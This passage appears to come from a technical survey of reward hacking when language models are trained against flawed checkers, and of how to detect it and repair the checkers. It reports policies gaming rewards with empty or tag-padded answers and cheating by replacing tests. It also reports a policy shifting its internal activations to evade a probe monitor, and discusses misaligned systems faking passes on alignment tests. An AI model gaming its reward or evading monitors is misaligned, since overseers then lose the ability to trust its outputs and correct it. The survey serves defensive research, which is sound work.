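A published reply argues that selection isn't always the better choice. It starts from Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (share of aligned systems that pass / share of misaligned systems that pass).

Training on the test usually makes a pass less informative, but it may also make more systems aligned. The table compares some invented cases with the original example.

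| | Aligned before the test | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection only | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training only teaches systems to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Training also makes some systems aligned | 30% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Training makes most systems aligned | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

In the last row, the test is useless by the end, but the laboratory still does better than it would with selection. It also needs only one attempt, which matters if each attempt costs billions of dollars.

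The reply suggests this could happen if training uses the test early, while the system is too weak to fake a pass, and the goals it forms at that stage persist as it becomes more capable. A test that penalises systems for admitting mistakes might instead favour dishonest ones and lower the share that are aligned. The reply also recommends using a good test on trial runs to learn which training methods fail, not only to discard individual systems.

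The two sides disagree about whether training on a test changes a system's goals or only its behaviour on the test. Neither offers an experiment on this. The RLVR results are only an analogy, and they are mixed. Training against checkers with random errors improved correctness, while training against checkers with easily triggered false positives often raised the reward without improving correctness.

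### Retries use up the checker

The 50% in the thought experiment assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently. A laboratory's ideas usually have a lot in common, so suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all of them work and a 90% chance that none do. A system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work, so a system that passes after one failure has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after two failures has a 1.2% chance.

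Retries do more damage if the laboratory uses each failure to adjust the next attempt, because selection gradually turns into training on the test. If the adjustments raise the pass rate of misaligned systems from 10% to 30%, a system that passes has only a 25% chance of being aligned, even if the share of aligned systems stays at 10%.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first test's errors. With two independent tests of this quality, a system that passes both has a 90% chance of being aligned. But independent checkers are hard to find. The nine language-model judges, for example, together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. A laboratory that expects many retries should therefore avoid using one of its tests for any decision until the end, and that test should work differently from the others.

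### Probing a checker before training

Before training a generator against a checker, an engineer can search for wrong answers that it accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, uses fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to find its faults. Ray generates wrong answers of known kinds, runs each through the checker and a stricter version of it, and examines those that only the original accepts.

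Ray tried this on simple checkers with deliberate faults. A mathematics checker accepted any answer whose first number was right, so it accepted 83% of the wrong answers in the test. Requiring a marked final answer lowered this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance lowered it to zero. Checking the answer for internal contradictions made no difference. Engineers can use step-by-step results like these to decide which repairs to make.

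Ray also tested existing open-source checkers. One, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. Those 10 contained the right value but didn't mark it as the final answer, so whether they should count as wrong depends on the rules of the task. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 correct ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third program, which checks structured data, could not read any of the 80 wrong inputs it was given, so it accepted none of them.

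A measured false-positive rate of zero therefore needs careful interpretation. Ray chose which kinds of error to include, so the 60 wrong answers were not a random sample. Even if they had been, seeing no acceptances would rule out only a false-positive rate above about 5%. The faults and tasks were also simple. A learned checker's flaws are harder to anticipate because it has no list of rules to inspect.

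### Which flaw will training find?

Which of a checker's false positives matter depends on the generator, so a list of them isn't enough. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose multiplying how often the generator produces a given kind of wrong answer by how often the checker accepts it. They call the product exposure and express it as the expected number of rewarded false positives per training step. Both rates can be measured before training.

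Suppose a training step has 256 answers. A trick that makes up 4% of answers and fools the checker 60% of the time has an exposure of about 6. Another trick that makes up 0.3% of answers and fools the checker 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. Lyu and colleagues would expect training to exploit the more common trick first, even though the checker is worse at rejecting the rarer one.

They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, seven language-model judges and 14 known kinds of false positive. On its own, the policy produced these false positives in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so they first fine-tuned it on data that contained each kind at a chosen rate. They then trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, without a KL penalty.

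Training exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only six, and the policy produced it most often in only two. The judges' accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted which flaws training would exploit. In six further runs with only two kinds of false positive, together making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, the first one exploited always had the higher exposure.

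No run on easy problems led to exploitation, even where exposure was high. On hard problems, where fewer answers earned a reward, GRPO reinforced an accepted false positive about 2.6 times as strongly as on easy ones. An engineer should therefore measure exposure on the hardest problems that training will include.

The method can miss flaws that nobody has thought of, and exposure before training predicts only which flaw appears first. In three of the six later runs, the other flaw had become dominant by step 300. The policy was also small, and the researchers had taught it the tricks.

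### Repairing and renewing the checker

The obvious way to fix known exploits is to fine-tune the checker to reject them. Li, Wu and Liu did this with the 30-billion-parameter judge that had rewarded empty answers. The average number of false positives in a run on MATH fell from 655 to 42, and none of the ten runs collapsed, whereas five had collapsed before the fine-tuning. The judge also stopped rewarding empty answers, although its new training data covered a different kind of exploit.

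The repair did not remove the underlying weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that searching the repaired judges again turned up new triggers that worked 8.75% to 31% of the time. The small policy didn't discover these during training, but a stronger policy or a longer run might. The result also depends on one combination of policy and judge.

Lyu and colleagues found that after they blocked one flaw in a judge, training could still exploit another. They repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one kind of false positive. In two of them, the rule blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often. Training had exploited a different flaw in the original runs, and it exploited that flaw again. In the other two, the rule blocked the flaw that training had exploited first. Training then exploited a different one, only 10 or 20 steps later than in the original runs.

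An engineer can keep updating the checker with the policy's latest outputs instead of repairing it once. This aims for local accuracy, so corrections must arrive before an exploit spreads. The survey describes a related test in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where an accurate checker replaced the flawed one on some training steps. Using it every tenth step was enough to turn a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing a collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

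In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a renewed checker in a different role. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on programming problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests. A second checker, called a monitor, looked for cheating so that training could penalise it. One kind of monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while writing an answer).

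A probe trained on data from other tasks failed to stop the cheating in most runs. The researchers then trained a new probe on outputs from three unmonitored runs in which the policy had learned to cheat. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, the policy never learned to cheat. The new probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the problems. But the policy was still learning to evade the probe in these runs. Its activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores about as much as with the original probe.

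Wong and colleagues also made artificial monitors by flipping true labels at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy. When updating a checker, making its mistakes less systematic may therefore help more than raising its accuracy by a few points.

### Staying close and stopping early

If the checker can't be repaired, an engineer can limit how much training relies on it. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on GSM8K's math problems with a small language-model judge as the reward. The judge saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Without restraint, the judge's scores rose sharply, while the policy's accuracy on new problems peaked early. The policy had learned to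 fill its answers with brackets and formatting tags.

A KL penalty prevented most of this, and so did a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change slightly. The gradient penalty gave better final accuracy, and a weaker judge with this penalty did as well as a stronger judge without it.

These penalties limit how training changes the policy, but they can't distinguish correct answers from false positives. Moya and colleagues point out that if a checker accepts everything, the reward has no gradient, so a gradient penalty has no effect, however many answers are wrong. Ackermann and colleagues found that the gradient grew when reward hacking began, which suggests it could be used to detect hacking. But they warn that for some rewards this signal could be misleading and the penalty could even cause hacking.

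Stopping training early avoids the later damage if the engineer knows when to stop. Lyu and colleagues found that in their main runs, a flaw became established after being rewarded about 230 to 800 times, and that doubling its exposure roughly halved the steps this took. An engineer could use such an estimate to decide when to start checking more often. Relying on it as a deadline would be risky, because exploitation in the six later runs began after only 62% to 73% of the predicted number of steps.

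A safer rule is to audit each checkpoint and keep the one with the most correct answers. This is filtering applied to checkpoints. It still optimizes against the audit somewhat, but much less than using the audit as a reward would, because the policy never trains on the audit's results.

Including easier problems may also help. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, this reduced cheating both with and without monitors, presumably because the policy had more chances to earn a reward without cheating. However, the policy then gets less practice on the problems it can't yet solve.

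### Why the training record is not enough

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the checker's false positives from the training record alone, even if the record includes every prompt, answer, verdict, parameter and gradient.

Training against a checker doesn't use any information about whether the answers it accepts are actually correct. Suppose two worlds have the same policy and the same checker, but every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. If training starts with the same random choices in both, the policy receives the same prompt, writes the same answer and gets the same verdict, so the update is the same too. Every later step is identical for the same reason.

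An alarm based only on this record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds. If it goes off 80% of the time when there are false positives, it also goes off 80% of the time when there are none.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify them. In the running example, the checker accepts 32 answers, of which 30 are correct and two are wrong. The record would be the same if those two were correct and the other 30 were wrong. An alarm that relies on this record would therefore give each answer the same verdict in both cases, and that verdict would be wrong in one of them.

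The same reversal rules out a guaranteed fix. Suppose an adjustment to training makes the two false positives less likely and the 30 correct answers no less likely. If the labels were swapped, the same adjustment would make the correct answers less likely and the false positives no less likely. This applies to KL penalties, gradient penalties and any other method that uses only the policy and the checker's verdicts.

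The proof covers guarantees that must hold for every possible definition of a correct answer. In practice, people know something about what a correct answer looks like. An engineer who sees a policy giving empty answers to mathematics problems can tell that something has gone wrong because she understands the task, even though the checker's verdicts don't show it. Subtler false positives, such as an explanation with a few irrelevant features, may need someone to check the answer properly.

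### Correcting training with audits

Moya and colleagues use audits to provide the missing information. At each training step, the auditor checks a random sample of the accepted answers. The method uses the wrong ones to estimate h, the direction in parameter space that makes false positives more likely. If the auditor checks a quarter of the accepted answers, the method counts each false positive four times to account for those in the unchecked answers.

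Simply moving the policy away from h could also make correct answers less likely, because both kinds of answer depend on the same parameters. The method therefore also estimates g, the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and removes the part of h that lies along it:

c = h − ((g · h) / (g · g)) × g.

It then subtracts a multiple of c from the ordinary training update. For small steps, this correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. If the checker accepts every correct answer, accepted answers are either correct or false positives, so any probability that the correction takes from false positives goes to correct answers.

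They tried this on the digit-replacement task, where copying a hint was enough to pass. The table gives results on new prompts after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs. It also includes a simpler version that subtracts h without removing anything.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Correct answers | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | None | 30.5% | 39.1% |
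| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with c subtracted | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with c subtracted | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with h subtracted | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with h subtracted | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run when c was subtracted, compared with 293 for auditing them all. Removing the part of h along g made learning faster but did not improve the final result. After five rounds of full auditing, the policy was right 85% of the time on a separate set of prompts, compared with 66% for the simpler version.

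This is strong evidence that a few audits can rescue training on a very bad checker, but the conditions were favourable. The audits were always right, and more than a third of the policy's answers were false positives from the start, so a random sample was almost certain to include many. If only 0.1% of accepted answers were false positives, 72 audits would have about a 7% chance of finding one. Random audits are better at reversing a common exploit than at catching a rare one before it spreads. To catch rare exploits, an engineer could audit unusual answers more often, as long as every accepted answer has some chance of being selected and its weight reflects that chance.

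### What to measure first

Before trusting a learned checker as a reward, an engineer needs to know its error rates on the policy's own outputs. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, at both the start and the end of training. The initial rates show whether the checker suits this policy, and the change in rates shows whether training has moved the policy toward outputs the checker misjudges. If an audit of 300 randomly chosen accepted answers finds no errors, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted answers are wrong at that point in training.

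The audit should also record what kind of mistake each false positive is, because ten that use the same trick are more worrying than ten unrelated ones. The multiplication experiment suggests this, since two equally large repairs differed by 38 points.

The figures for the end of training require a trial run, which should match the planned run as closely as possible, with the same policy, hard problems and answer format. It also needs enough steps, since some exploits appear only after several hundred. One clean trial isn't strong evidence, because runs that differ only in their random seed can end very differently. If one run in five collapses, an engineer would need 14 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

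During the real run, the engineer should log an independent score of correctness beside the reward, and never use that score as a reward. If the reward rises while the independent score stays flat or falls, the engineer should stop and read the accepted answers. The best source for the score is a program that computes the true answer, where one exists. If the score has to come from another language model, people should check a sample of its verdicts, particularly on the answers with the highest rewards, because those may have fooled both models.
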